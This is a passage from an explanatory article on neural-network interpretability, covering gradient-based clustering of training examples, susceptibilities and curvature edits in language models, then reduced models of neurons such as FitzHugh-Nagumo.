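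The disagreement matters because researchers often use clusters to plan lesions. In the four-unit example, suppose a researcher groups units by their activations and removes h1 and h2. Both outputs then lose their dependence on x1. If the researcher instead groups units by their effects and removes h1 and h3, y1 becomes zero and y2 doesn't change. Someone who wants to remove one ability without harming another therefore needs clusters based on effects. Clusters based on activations are more useful for finding which units carry a kind of information, but like probes, they don't show what the network uses that information for.

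Lange and colleagues point out that recognising digits may have no meaningful modular solution. The two families might agree more on a task like the one with four independent functions, where each input affects only one output.

They also found that dropout raised Q sharply while hardly changing the number of clusters. They attribute this to dropout making the units in a cluster behave like near-copies of one another, so that the network still works when some are missing. This may also be why dropout strengthened the clusters in the weight graphs. A better clustering score can therefore mean more redundancy instead of a clearer division of labour.

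Copies are unlikely to explain all the lesion results. Hod and colleagues also trained VGG networks without dropout or a weight penalty, and three of their four clustering methods still found more damaging groups than expected by chance. Where copies do exist, researchers can remove the whole cluster to get round the redundancy that hides the effect of single lesions.

### Training for separable clusters

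If ordinary training doesn't produce separate modules, researchers can encourage them by adjusting the initial weights. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden unit one of ten tags. They multiplied the weights between units with the same tag by 4.6 and the weights between units with different tags by 0.6, then trained as usual. After pruning, the normalised cut was 5.75 instead of 8.88, and the share of link weight leaving a cluster was 48 per cent instead of 74 per cent. Accuracy on new digits was still about 98 per cent. The method did not work nearly as well in convolutional networks.

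They also added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the Laplacian to the loss so that training would reduce them. This works because an eigenvalue has a derivative with respect to each weight. In a smaller pruned network, the added terms lowered the normalised cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but accuracy on new digits fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a simpler measure for the weights between two layers:

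C = sum of squared weights inside clusters / sum of all squared weights

A layer with completely separate clusters has a C of 1, and k clusters have a C of about 1/k by chance. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, spectral clustering with two clusters gave a C of only 0.6, against 0.5 by chance. Grouping units by how similarly their weights changed during training helped a little, but the clusters were still heavily entangled. Results for the small language model Pythia-70m were similar.

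The researchers then rewarded separation during training:

total loss = prediction loss − λC

Here λ sets the strength of the reward. They divided the units into four equal blocks in advance, because starting from spectral clusters made no lasting difference. A small language-model-style network trained on modular addition learned the task completely, and every part of the network became fully separable.

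Separable training also gave smaller circuits on CIFAR-10, which leaves researchers with fewer connections to examine. For each class, the researchers repeatedly removed connections that weren't needed to recognise it, then counted the remaining parameters. On average, the ordinary network's circuits had 61 per cent more parameters than those of the separably trained network. The reward acts directly against only 1,024 connections between blocks, out of 271,424 parameters. Removing those connections can't account for a difference this large, so training must have reorganised the rest of the network too.

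However, the blocks did not become more specialised. Golechha and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 network with one block switched off, and with only one block switched on. One block was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but blocks in ordinary networks specialised in classes as well. In the language model Gemma, trained on chemistry questions, blocks hardly specialised in any category of question, with or without the reward. The version trained for separable clusters also did worse on the questions.

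When a layer is split into separate blocks, a signal can't cross between them within that layer. The next layer can still mix their outputs unless its blocks line up with those of the layer before.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that their measure may work at the wrong level of detail. Part of the problem may be that it groups units, while the meaningful parts of a network may be directions. In the two-unit network from the first section, h1 and h2 have weights of the same size to each input and each output. Clustering on a weight graph therefore has no basis for separating them, although two directions in the hidden layer form separate channels. So a network's function can have separate parts even when its units don't form clusters. A researcher could cluster directions instead, but would first have to find the right ones.

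## Grouping training examples by their effect on the weights

Clustering units is useful only if units are the right parts to group. Researchers can avoid that assumption by grouping training examples instead. Two examples belong together if training on either would change the weights in much the same way. Researchers then don't have to decide beforehand whether a skill is in a unit, a direction or a whole layer.

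### Comparing gradients

The loss on each example has its own gradient with respect to the weights, which describes what the network would learn from that example. In a network with two weights, for instance, three examples A, B and C might have gradients (2, 0), (10, 1) and (0, 1).

With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on A changes the weights by (−0.02, 0). This lowers B's loss by about 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 and leaves C's loss unchanged. In general, a small step on one example lowers another example's loss by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of their gradients. The dot product is the sum of the products of matching entries, which for A and B is 2 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 20.

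B's gradient is five times as long as A's, perhaps only because the network is currently worse at B. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both lengths:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

| Pair | Distance between gradients | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8.06 | 20 | 0.995 |
| A and C | 2.24 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

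Grouping by ordinary distance would put A with C, although learning from A does not help the network with C. Cosine similarity puts A with B. A cosine similarity of −1 would mean that learning from one example undoes what the network learned from the other.

### Quanta discovery from gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used this idea to look for the separate skills of a language model. They wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly as models get larger, although particular abilities often appear suddenly. They hypothesised that networks learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. In this view, a network either has a given quantum or lacks it, larger networks have more of them, and the smooth curve is an average over many small jumps.

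They tested a small model from the Pythia family, with 19 million parameters apart from those that convert tokens to and from activations. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose 10,000 tokens from text held back for testing, each with a loss below 0.1, which means that the model gave the correct token a probability above 90 per cent. Leave out tokens that the model could predict by copying a phrase from earlier in the text.
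2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each token and divide it by its length.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity c of every pair and convert it to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π, which lies between 0 and 1.
4. Apply spectral clustering to the table of angular similarities, with 400 clusters.

They chose tokens with a low loss because a model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for predicting it. They also expected low-loss tokens to depend on fewer quanta. They left out copied phrases because these are very common and the method clustered them poorly in early tests.

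In the three-example case, the angular similarities are 0.97 for A and B, 0.50 for A and C, and 0.53 for B and C. Even unrelated examples therefore have links of about half strength, so a cluster can be detected only if its internal links are clearly stronger.

Many, but not all, of the 400 clusters made sense. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a shared reason. This is probably in part because backpropagation starts at the output, where examples with the same correct token produce similar corrections. Some clusters were more abstract. One contained continuations of number sequences, where the correct number often differed between examples. In a second model, trained on simple stories, one cluster contained the word "time" after "Once upon a". Another contained nouns that the story had already mentioned.

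The method puts each token in exactly one cluster, so it assumes that each prediction depends on one quantum. Michaud and colleagues say this assumption is probably unrealistic. When they compared models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, which suggests that several quanta contribute. For example, if two quanta have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), a token whose prediction depends on both might have the gradient (1, 1). This gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the other two, but the method still assigns the token to only one cluster.

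They also tested the method on a problem with a known answer, training a network on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies they had set. In each subtask, the network had to classify the number of 1s at three particular positions in a string of bits as odd or even. Gradients were more similar within a subtask than between subtasks, as expected, but the cluster sizes did not match the subtask frequencies. By design, the tenth most common subtask was about 1/25 as common as the first, giving a slope of −1.4 on a logarithmic plot of size against rank. The clusters gave a slope of about −1.1, which would make the tenth about 1/13 as common as the first.

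This weakens one of the arguments for the hypothesis. The theory predicts a slope of −1.08 for the language model's clusters, based on how loss falls with model size. The measured slope was −1.24, which Michaud and colleagues consider compatible because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But in the artificial test, the measured slope was too shallow by 0.3. If the same bias affected the language model, the true slope would be even further from the prediction. The clusters may still be useful as lists of examples to study, but their sizes are weak evidence of how often the model uses each skill.

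### Eigenvectors of the tangent kernel

Clustering forces each example into one group. Eigenvectors are more flexible, because one example can contribute to several of them. Suppose we put the gradients of a network's outputs, instead of its loss, into a Jacobian J, with a row for each example and a column for each weight. The product J·Jᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of rows. This table is the empirical neural tangent kernel. (With several outputs, each example has a row for each output.)

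If we treat the gradients of A, B and C as output gradients, the kernel is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 101 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying in the other order, Jᵀ·J, gives a table with a row and a column for each weight:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 104 | 10 |
| Weight 2 | 10 | 2 |

The kernel has eigenvalues 104.97, 1.03 and 0, and the weight table has 104.97 and 1.03. The non-zero eigenvalues always match. If v is an eigenvector of the weight table with non-zero eigenvalue λ, then JᵀJv = λv. Multiplying both sides by J gives JJᵀ(Jv) = λ(Jv), so Jv is an eigenvector of the kernel with the same eigenvalue. The same argument works in the opposite direction.

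Researchers can therefore use whichever table is smaller. With 10,000 examples, 19 million weights and one output, the kernel has 100 million entries, compared with about 360 trillion in the weight table. Each eigenvector u of the kernel is a pattern across examples, and Jᵀu is the matching direction in the weights, so together they show which examples depend on which combination of weights.

The original tangent kernel comes from the theory of very wide networks, whose weights hardly move during training, so the kernel and the training data determine the function the network learns. The weights of most real networks move much further, but the kernel computed after training can sometimes approximate what the network has learned. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) therefore tests whether this kernel's leading eigenvectors match the features of two small networks that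 researchers already understand.

One network had to compress 50 artificial features into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct them, so it could store them in superposition. The eigenvalues dropped sharply after the fiftieth, and another drop separated the features the network could reconstruct from those it could not. Some features counted more than others in the loss, so Lin rescaled the kernel to account for this. The leading eigenvectors matched only the more important features when Lin used the rescaling that the theory recommends, but they matched nearly all 50 with a weaker rescaling, which Lin found by trying several strengths. However, this network has a separate output for each feature, which makes its features easier to find than those inside a language model.

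The other network learned to add numbers modulo 29, using waves as in the example from the first section. Its kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues, the number expected for waves of 14 frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, in two variables. The individual eigenvectors mixed several waves, so Lin rotated them within each group to look for directions that change smoothly from one input number to the next. After rotation, one group matched waves in the two input numbers, and the other approximately matched waves in their sum and difference.

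The group for the separate inputs existed before training. It comes from the way the network receives its inputs, so it isn't evidence of learning. The group for sums and differences is more informative. Its eigenvalues jumped when the network suddenly began to solve unseen examples, although its eigenvectors had been approaching the right waves for some time. A researcher who looked only at the finished network could easily have attributed both groups to training. Lin also had to supply the assumption about smoothness, and language models have no equally obvious ordering of inputs. Lin has not yet applied the method to transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

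### Susceptibilities

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny step away from the trained weights, while susceptibilities describe what happens across a whole region around them. In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat a small change in the training data as the outside influence and measure the response of one component of the network.

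Suppose the training data contained slightly more legal text. Training would favour slightly different weights, and a component's contribution to the loss would change. The susceptibility is the rate of this change. For a single token in its context, we can calculate it without retraining the network:

χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

Here w is a set of weights drawn from the region around the trained weights, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token, and L is the average loss over all the text. The quantity φ is the rise in average loss when only the component's weights change to their values in w. Cov is the covariance of two quantities, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if the two tend to rise together.

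The probability of drawing w is proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

where w* is the trained weights. The term with L makes weights with a high loss unlikely, and the term with γ makes distant weights unlikely. To draw from this distribution, a program starts at w* and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move down the loss, a pull back towards w* and some random noise.

For example, let a component have one weight with a trained value of 0, and let the average loss be w². Example D depends heavily on this weight and has a loss of 3w². Example E doesn't depend on it at all. For simplicity, take three equally likely draws:

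| w | φ | ℓ − L for D | ℓ − L for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

For D, the covariance is 4/3 − (2/3)(4/3) = 0.44, so χ is −0.44. For E, χ is +0.22. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the component helps predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that it suppresses it. E shows that a positive value can also mean only that the example depends on the component less than most examples do.

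Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They put the results in a table with a row for each token and a column for each head, then looked for the table's main directions of variation. A single direction accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in one layer and 99 per cent in the other. The analysis still separated heads that continue repeated phrases from heads that predict common short sequences, as earlier studies of the same kind of model had done by other methods.

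The susceptibilities hardly correlated with how much the loss rose when the researchers switched a head off. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that susceptibilities provide new information. A very noisy measure would also give a low correlation, so the match with the known heads is the better evidence.

### The clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. They took 60,000 tokens with their contexts from each of 13 parts of the Pile, a collection of text and code, for a total of 780,000 token-context pairs. Each pair had one susceptibility for each attention head. They rescaled the values so that every head had the same spread, then subtracted each pair's average over the heads to remove a response that all the pairs shared.

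They then linked each pair to its nearest neighbours and searched for well-separated groups around randomly chosen starting points. They judged each group by its conductance, the share of its link weight that leads outside it, as in the normalised cut. After each search, they removed the pairs they had found and searched again.

The researchers found 510 clusters. A language model suggested labels, which they checked by hand. In most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the members.

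The clusters reflect how a token is used as well as which token it is. An asterisk that means multiplication is in different clusters from one that marks italics, and an opening bracket in f(x) is in a different cluster from one in a list of multiple-choice answers. Different tokens can also share a cluster. One contains the letters h, u, y, o and w when they are variables after a multiplication sign, and another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would". Some clusters form sequences, such as the separate clusters for the start of a tag in a web page, its name, its attributes and its closing bracket.

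Gordon and colleagues then compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. They counted a feature as a match if it responded unusually strongly to the tokens in one cluster and only weakly to tokens from others. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (51 per cent) had a match. The features came from Pythia-70M, a larger model, because no suitable ones were available for Pythia-14M.

Neither sparse autoencoders nor susceptibilities have been shown to find the real parts of a network, so the value of their agreement depends on whether both could be wrong in the same way. Sparse autoencoders use activations, while susceptibilities use changes in loss when the weights move. Random errors in one calculation are unlikely to reappear in the other, so the matching clusters are probably not just sampling noise.

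But both methods use text with the same regularities. Any method that can detect the word "will" could produce a group for it, whether or not the network has a mechanism for that group. Because the features came from a different model, the matches are better evidence of patterns in the text than of a mechanism in Pythia-14M. A useful control would group tokens by the text alone, for instance by each token and the one before it, and count how many of those groups match a feature. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate. Several features can be active on one token, but their algorithm never puts a token-context pair in more than one cluster, so a real pattern could easily go unmatched.

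They also tested whether the clusters remain tightly linked in larger models. They kept the clusters from Pythia-14M but recalculated the links using susceptibilities from models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters' conductance stayed well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random groups. However, when they searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. As possible reasons, they suggest that sampling is harder with more weights, that distances are noisier with more heads, and that larger models may respond to more patterns at once.

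The sampling problem may be serious. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examined the same type of sampler in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. With a pull strong enough to keep the predictions the same, the samples reflected only the pull and gave no useful information about the loss. The paper was estimating a different quantity, so this doesn't show that the susceptibilities are wrong, but it raises doubts about whether samples in models of this size describe the network near its trained weights.

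Ji and colleagues then kept their own samples within a region where the predictions hardly changed. On artificial sequences of brackets, they estimated how tightly the task constrains the weights of each of the model's 144 components. This ranked the components similarly to ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. So even with careful sampling, a weight-based measure may agree with ablation on one kind of input but not on another.

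### Memorised and shared knowledge

The tangent kernel is also related to the Hessian of the loss. When the loss is the squared error and the network's errors are small, the weight table Jᵀ·J is approximately proportional to the Hessian. The loss therefore curves steeply, on average, along directions with large eigenvalues. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used this average curvature to separate weights that serve many examples from weights that serve only a few.

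Earlier studies had found that the loss on a memorised example curves very steeply, because a small change to the weights can destroy the memory. When the loss is averaged over many examples, however, it curves only slightly along the directions specific to single examples. Suppose there are 1,000 memorised examples, and each has a curvature of 100 along its own private direction and 1 along a direction they all share. The average curvature is 100/1,000 = 0.1 along each private direction and 1 along the shared one. Removing the flattest directions should therefore remove memorised text first.

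Instead of the full curvature matrix, Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it needs only two tables of a million entries each:

curvature ≈ G ⊗ A

A is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the list of activations entering the layer, and G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output. The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of one matrix multiplies the whole of the other. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from A and one from G, defines a direction in the layer's weights, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates the curvature along it. The researchers kept the directions with the highest curvature until these accounted for a chosen share of the total, and set the weights' components along the others to zero.

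They first tested this on an image classifier that had learned wrong labels for a tenth of its training pictures, so they knew what it had memorised. After the edit, the network gave the memorised label for 3.5 per cent of these pictures, down from 81.6 per cent, and the correct label for 66.5 per cent, up from 10.5 per cent. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent.

They then edited three layers of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Before the edit, it could recite 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised training passages word for word, and afterwards it could recite 3.4 per cent. On a separate set of famous quotations, recitation fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. A method trained on examples of memorised text left it at 60.0 per cent. Other abilities suffered to different degrees:

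| Task | Share of original performance after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote the same working as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or used specialised directions to calculate. The pattern was clearer for facts. Accuracy fell by 78 per cent on some of the rarest types, such as the names of companies' chief executives, but hardly changed on some of the most common.

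The separation is a matter of degree. In one layer, memorised text activated the flatter half of the directions only about 23 per cent more strongly than other text did. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. A simpler edit, which removed the weakest singular directions of the weight matrices without using gradients, did almost as well in this model, leaving recitation at 3.0 per cent for the passages and 17.5 per cent for the quotations. The curvature edit had a larger advantage in a model with 1 billion parameters, where it reduced recitation of the quotations to 27.7 per cent, compared with 39.6 per cent for the simpler edit. The method needs no labels to rank the directions, but the researchers used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

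### Two objections to clustering examples

The forum post mentioned in the first section, which called the study of weights and activations close to hopeless, also considered clustering examples by their gradients. Its author raised two objections, one of which is that each example is only a fragment of the pattern behind it. For example, a sentence about a king contains very little of the social order that produces kings, so clusters of sentences will not reproduce that order.

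Gordon and colleagues' theory provides a partial reply. They imagine a table of the probability of every next token in every context, and define the patterns in the text as the singular vectors of this table. For example, a full stop may lead to a capitalised word or to a new line, and one pattern is the contrast between contexts that favour one and contexts that favour the other. Each example is then a mixture of patterns:

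susceptibility of an example = sum over patterns of (strength of the pattern in the example × the network's response to the pattern) − a constant

Averaging many impure examples can reveal a pattern that no single example shows clearly. Suppose each example's vector is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a unique part of length 3, and the unique parts are at right angles to one another and to the shared part. Two such examples have a cosine similarity of 0.1. But in the average of 100 examples, the unique parts combine to a length of only 0.3, and the average has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the shared part.

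This works only if the pattern affects the network's predictions in a similar way in many examples. Patterns involving brackets, verbs and dates do, and those are the kinds found in the clusters. A social order might affect predictions about taxes, battles and marriages in different ways, and clustering would then produce several unrelated groups or none. Gordon and colleagues can't calculate the patterns directly, since nobody knows the true probability of every token in every context, so the link between their clusters and these patterns is still a hypothesis. The objection is strong if the aim is to find the causes behind the text, but much weaker if it is to find which predictions a network handles in similar ways.

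The other objection is that the method needs a lot of storage and computation, since each gradient is as large as the network. For Pythia-14M, 780,000 gradients of 14 million numbers would fill about 44 terabytes at four bytes per number. Michaud and colleagues say their method is not scalable. Even with 10,000 tokens and the small Pythia model, computing the similarity table took a few hours on a powerful graphics processor.

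Researchers can reduce this storage with random projection, which replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of numbers. To get each number, they flip the signs of a random selection of the gradient's entries and then add up all the entries, using the same flips for every example. Dot products between the short lists, suitably scaled, are close to those between the full gradients. With 4,096 numbers per example, the 44 terabytes shrink to about 13 gigabytes, and the typical error in a cosine similarity near zero is about 1/√4,096 = 0.016. This is accurate enough to distinguish a similarity of 0.1 from zero, but not one of 0.01. Researchers still have to compute every full gradient once, but they can discard it after projecting it.

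K-FAC also avoids storing separate gradients, because it needs only two running averages for each layer. Susceptibilities reduce storage further, to one number per component for each example. With 100 attention heads, 780,000 examples would need only about 0.3 gigabytes. But calculating susceptibilities requires computing the loss on every example for many different draws of the weights. The method also loses detail, since two examples that use different weights in the same head can have the same susceptibility.

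## Building a smaller model with the same qualitative behaviour

The methods so far look for structure in the full network. A coarse model is a smaller model with the same qualitative behaviour. It may have only two equations, so a person can often work through it by hand. It is harder to tell whether the full network's behaviour has the same cause.

### Reduced models and toy models

Researchers build a reduced model either by simplifying the full system's equations step by step or by fitting a simple formula to the system's behaviour. They can then run the reduced model and the full system on the same inputs and measure how much their outputs differ.

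A researcher can build a toy model from a few assumptions, without starting from a particular system, to find out what those assumptions are enough to produce. The three colours stored in two units were a toy model of superposition. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, distinguishes toy models that belong to an established theory from those that stand alone. The Ising model, which belongs to statistical mechanics, treats a magnet as a grid of arrows that each point up or down and affect only their neighbours. This is enough to reproduce the sudden loss of magnetism at a critical temperature. The predator-prey equations, which stand alone, use no general theory of ecology to show how the numbers of foxes and rabbits can rise and fall in cycles.

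In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) contrasts toy models with effective theories, which describe a system at one scale and leave out the finer ones. Effective theories have to be accurate, and physicists can sometimes derive them from a more detailed description. Toy models are useful for finding the minimum needed to produce a phenomenon.

Toy models and reduced models support different kinds of explanation. A how-possibly explanation gives a mechanism that could produce the behaviour, and a how-actually explanation gives the mechanism that does produce it in the system under study. In *Analogue Quantum Simulation*, Hangleiter, Carolan and Thébault (2021) urge physicists to distinguish these aims when they use one quantum system to imitate another, because each aim has its own conditions for success. A toy model alone gives only a how-possibly explanation. A reduced model comes closer to a how-actually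 explanation, but only of the system it was derived from. If that system is a simulation of a brain cell, researchers still have to compare the simulation with real cells.

### From four variables to two

The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes how a nerve fibre of the squid produces a spike, the brief jump in voltage that neurons use as a signal. It has four variables: the voltage V and three "gates", m, h and n, which control the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane. The equation for the voltage is

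C·dV/dt = −g_Na·m³h·(V − E_Na) − g_K·n⁴·(V − E_K) − g_L·(V − E_L) + I

The first term is the sodium current, which raises the voltage during a spike, and the second is the potassium current, which lowers it again. The third is a small leak, and I is the current an experimenter injects. C, the g's and the E's are constants. Each gate has its own equation, so the model has four equations, and researchers usually have to solve them by computer.

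*Dimensionality Reduction and Phase Plane Analysis*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, removes two of the variables. The gate m reacts much faster than anything else in the model, so the chapter replaces it with the value it would settle at for the present voltage. The gates h and n are slower, and h falls in almost the same way as n rises. During a spike, the pair (n, h) stays close to the line h = b − a·n, so a single variable w = a·n can stand for both. *A model of on/off transitions in neurons of the deep cerebellar nuclei* credits FitzHugh with first noticing this line in the squid model, and looks for the same relation in a model of a different kind of neuron.

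A model needs at least two variables to fire repetitively. If voltage were the only variable, each voltage would have a single rate of change, so the voltage could not rise through a value and later fall back through it. A second variable can differ between the rise and the fall, which allows the same voltage to have a different rate of change each time.

The FitzHugh-Nagumo model is simpler still:

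v′ = v − v³/3 − w + I  
w′ = 0.08(v + 0.7 − 0.8w)

Here v′ and w′ are the rates of change of v and w. The variable v behaves like the voltage. When v is near zero, an increase in v makes it rise faster, which starts the spike. The cubic term stops the rise, and the recovery variable w follows v slowly and pulls it back down.

Izhikevich and FitzHugh (2006), in *FitzHugh-Nagumo model*, explain that FitzHugh wanted to separate the mathematics of excitation from the chemistry of sodium and potassium. At the suggestion of the head of his laboratory, he modified an existing pair of equations for an electrical oscillator until they had a stable resting state and fired when stimulated. The result is closer in origin to a toy model designed to resemble a known system than to a reduction, as people often call it, because FitzHugh did not get his equations by simplifying those of Hodgkin and Huxley.

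### Finding the onset of firing with the Jacobian

The Jacobian of the FitzHugh-Nagumo model fits in a small table:

| | nudge v | nudge w |
|---|---|---|
| change in v′ | 1 − v² | −1 |
| change in w′ | 0.08 | −0.064 |

As in the recurrent networks, a fixed point is stable if its eigenvalues have negative real parts. For a 2×2 matrix, we can check this from the product and sum of the eigenvalues, without computing each one. Their product is −0.064(1 − v²) + 0.08 = 0.016 + 0.064v², which is always positive, so their real parts have the same sign. Their sum is the sum of the diagonal entries, 0.936 − v². The resting state is therefore stable when v² is above 0.936 and unstable when it is below. For negative v, the boundary is at v = −0.967.

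We find the current that puts the resting state there by setting both rates of change to zero. The second equation gives w = (−0.967 + 0.7)/0.8 = −0.334. The first gives I = w − v + v³/3 = −0.334 + 0.967 − 0.302 = 0.331. The same calculation at v = +0.967 gives I = 1.419.

| Current I | v at the fixed point | Eigenvalues | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.20 | −0.25 ± 0.21i | returns to rest |
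| 0.331 | −0.967 | ±0.28i | resting state loses stability |
| 0.5 | −0.80 | 0.14 ± 0.19i | fires repeatedly |
| 1.419 | 0.967 | ±0.28i | fixed point regains stability |
| 1.5 | 1.03 | −0.07 ± 0.28i | settles at a high voltage |

A few lines of algebra give the range of currents in which the fixed point is unstable and the model has to keep firing. The Jacobian of a network with thousands of units contains the same kind of information, but nobody could find the ends of such a range by looking at it.

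The Jacobian still describes only the response to small nudges. In a narrow range just below I = 0.331, the model returns to rest after a small nudge, but a larger one starts repetitive firing. We need higher derivatives to predict this. They also show that firing begins at full size, whereas in some other models the oscillations grow gradually from nothing as the current increases. *Changes in the criticality of Hopf bifurcations* finds that certain standard ways of simplifying models with fast and slow variables, including the Hodgkin-Huxley model, can turn one type of onset into the other. A reduced model may therefore start firing at about the right current but with the wrong type of onset.

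### What two variables can explain

The two-variable model helps us understand several behaviours of real neurons and the Hodgkin-Huxley model that otherwise seem odd. One is excitation block, in which a repeatedly firing neuron falls silent when the current gets stronger. In the table, this happens at the highest currents, where the fixed point has become stable again.

Another is a spike that occurs when an inhibiting current stops. Suppose we hold I at −1 until the model settles, at v = −1.64 and w = −1.17, and then return I to zero. The lowest value of v − v³/3 for negative v is −0.67, so with w at −1.17, v′ is at least −0.67 + 1.17 = 0.5. The voltage therefore rises, and w changes too slowly to stop it from passing zero, so the model fires a full spike without any exciting current.

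Whether the model fires also depends on how fast the current changes. If the current rises slowly, and not too far, the resting state shifts gradually and the model follows it without firing. The same increase made suddenly can leave the model far enough from its new resting state to fire a spike.

Izhikevich and FitzHugh also use the model to explain why the Hodgkin-Huxley neuron has no exact firing threshold. A slightly stronger pulse can produce a slightly larger spike, so spikes of every intermediate size are possible. But nearby paths separate so sharply that intermediate spikes are rare, and the neuron seems to follow an all-or-none rule. *Deterministic, stochastic, and mean-field PDE models in neuroscience* describes a different family of simple neurons, integrate-and-fire models, in which the voltage rises to a fixed threshold and then resets. Because the modeller sets this threshold,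 these models can't explain why neurons seem to have one.

The FitzHugh-Nagumo model doesn't represent sodium or potassium, so it can't predict the effect of a drug that blocks sodium channels. It is useful for studying which kinds of behaviour appear, and in what order, as the current changes.

### Fitting a reduced model to a cortical neuron

FitzHugh chose the form of his equations, whereas Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024) searched for the form of a reduced model in data from a detailed one, in *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*. They studied large output neurons in the part of the rat's cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. Each of these neurons gets thousands of inputs per second through synapses (contacts with other neurons) spread over its long branches, called dendrites.

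Recording the time and place of every input in a living animal is very difficult, so the researchers used simulations. They built seven detailed models with different electrical properties, using the shapes they had measured from five real neurons. They placed the models at 81 positions in a simulated piece of cortex and simulated the touch of nine whiskers.

They then looked for the features of the input that best predicted a spike. They grouped the synapses by whether they excite or inhibit the neuron, by how long ago they were active (in steps of one millisecond) and by how far they are from the cell body (in steps of 50 micrometres). An optimisation program found the best weight for each distance and each time. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the neuron had just fired and was briefly less excitable, so they subtracted a penalty for a recent spike:

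net input = sum over active synapses of (distance weight × time weight) − penalty

Inhibitory synapses count negatively. A fixed curve turns the net input into the probability of a spike. In the first model to be reduced, the distance weights fell to about zero at 500 micrometres. Excitatory inputs counted most about 4 milliseconds after they arrived, and inhibitory inputs about 9 milliseconds after.

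The researchers then removed or simplified one feature at a time. The AUC in the table is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen case with a spike higher than a randomly chosen case without one.

| Version of the reduced model | AUC |
|---|---|
| All three features | 0.990 |
| No penalty for a recent spike | 0.949 |
| Equal weights for all distances up to 500 micrometres | 0.955 |
| Equal weights for all times in the last 50 milliseconds | 0.959 |

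Adding the types of cell that the inputs came from did not improve the predictions.

The work's headline accuracy of 97 per cent is the share of trials in which the reduced version of the first neuron model correctly predicted whether a spike would occur within 25 milliseconds of the touch. The exact value, 96.7 per cent, was the highest of the seven reduced models. The average was 90.9 per cent and the lowest was 85.0. The median AUC of the seven was also 0.97, but AUC is a different measure and, unlike accuracy, does not depend on how often the neuron fires. A model that always predicts a spike would be 80 per cent accurate for a neuron that fires on 80 per cent of trials.

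All seven reduced models had similar weights, penalties and curves, although the neurons had different shapes and electrical properties. The researchers could therefore ask why real neurons of this type respond to such different sets of whiskers. Moving a model neuron to a new position in the network, which changes its inputs, altered its responses more than changing its shape or electrical properties did. The researchers also removed the whisker-evoked input from one group of neurons deeper in the cortex. The reduced models then responded to fewer whiskers, which agreed with an earlier experiment on living rats. This is more than a how-possibly explanation because the comparison with rats tests an intervention as well as a match.

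The simple form of the model is surprising, because dendrites can do much more than add up their inputs. In one of the detailed models, a local calcium spike occurred in the dendrites in 18 per cent of trials. The reduced model was correct in 86 per cent of these trials and 90 per cent of the others, a difference that could be chance. The complicated mechanisms still have an effect, though. When the researchers removed one type of receptor, which responds nonlinearly to voltage, the neuron fired less and the reduced model's best weights changed. The original weights had included that receptor's average effect, so they didn't depend only on the dendrites' shape.

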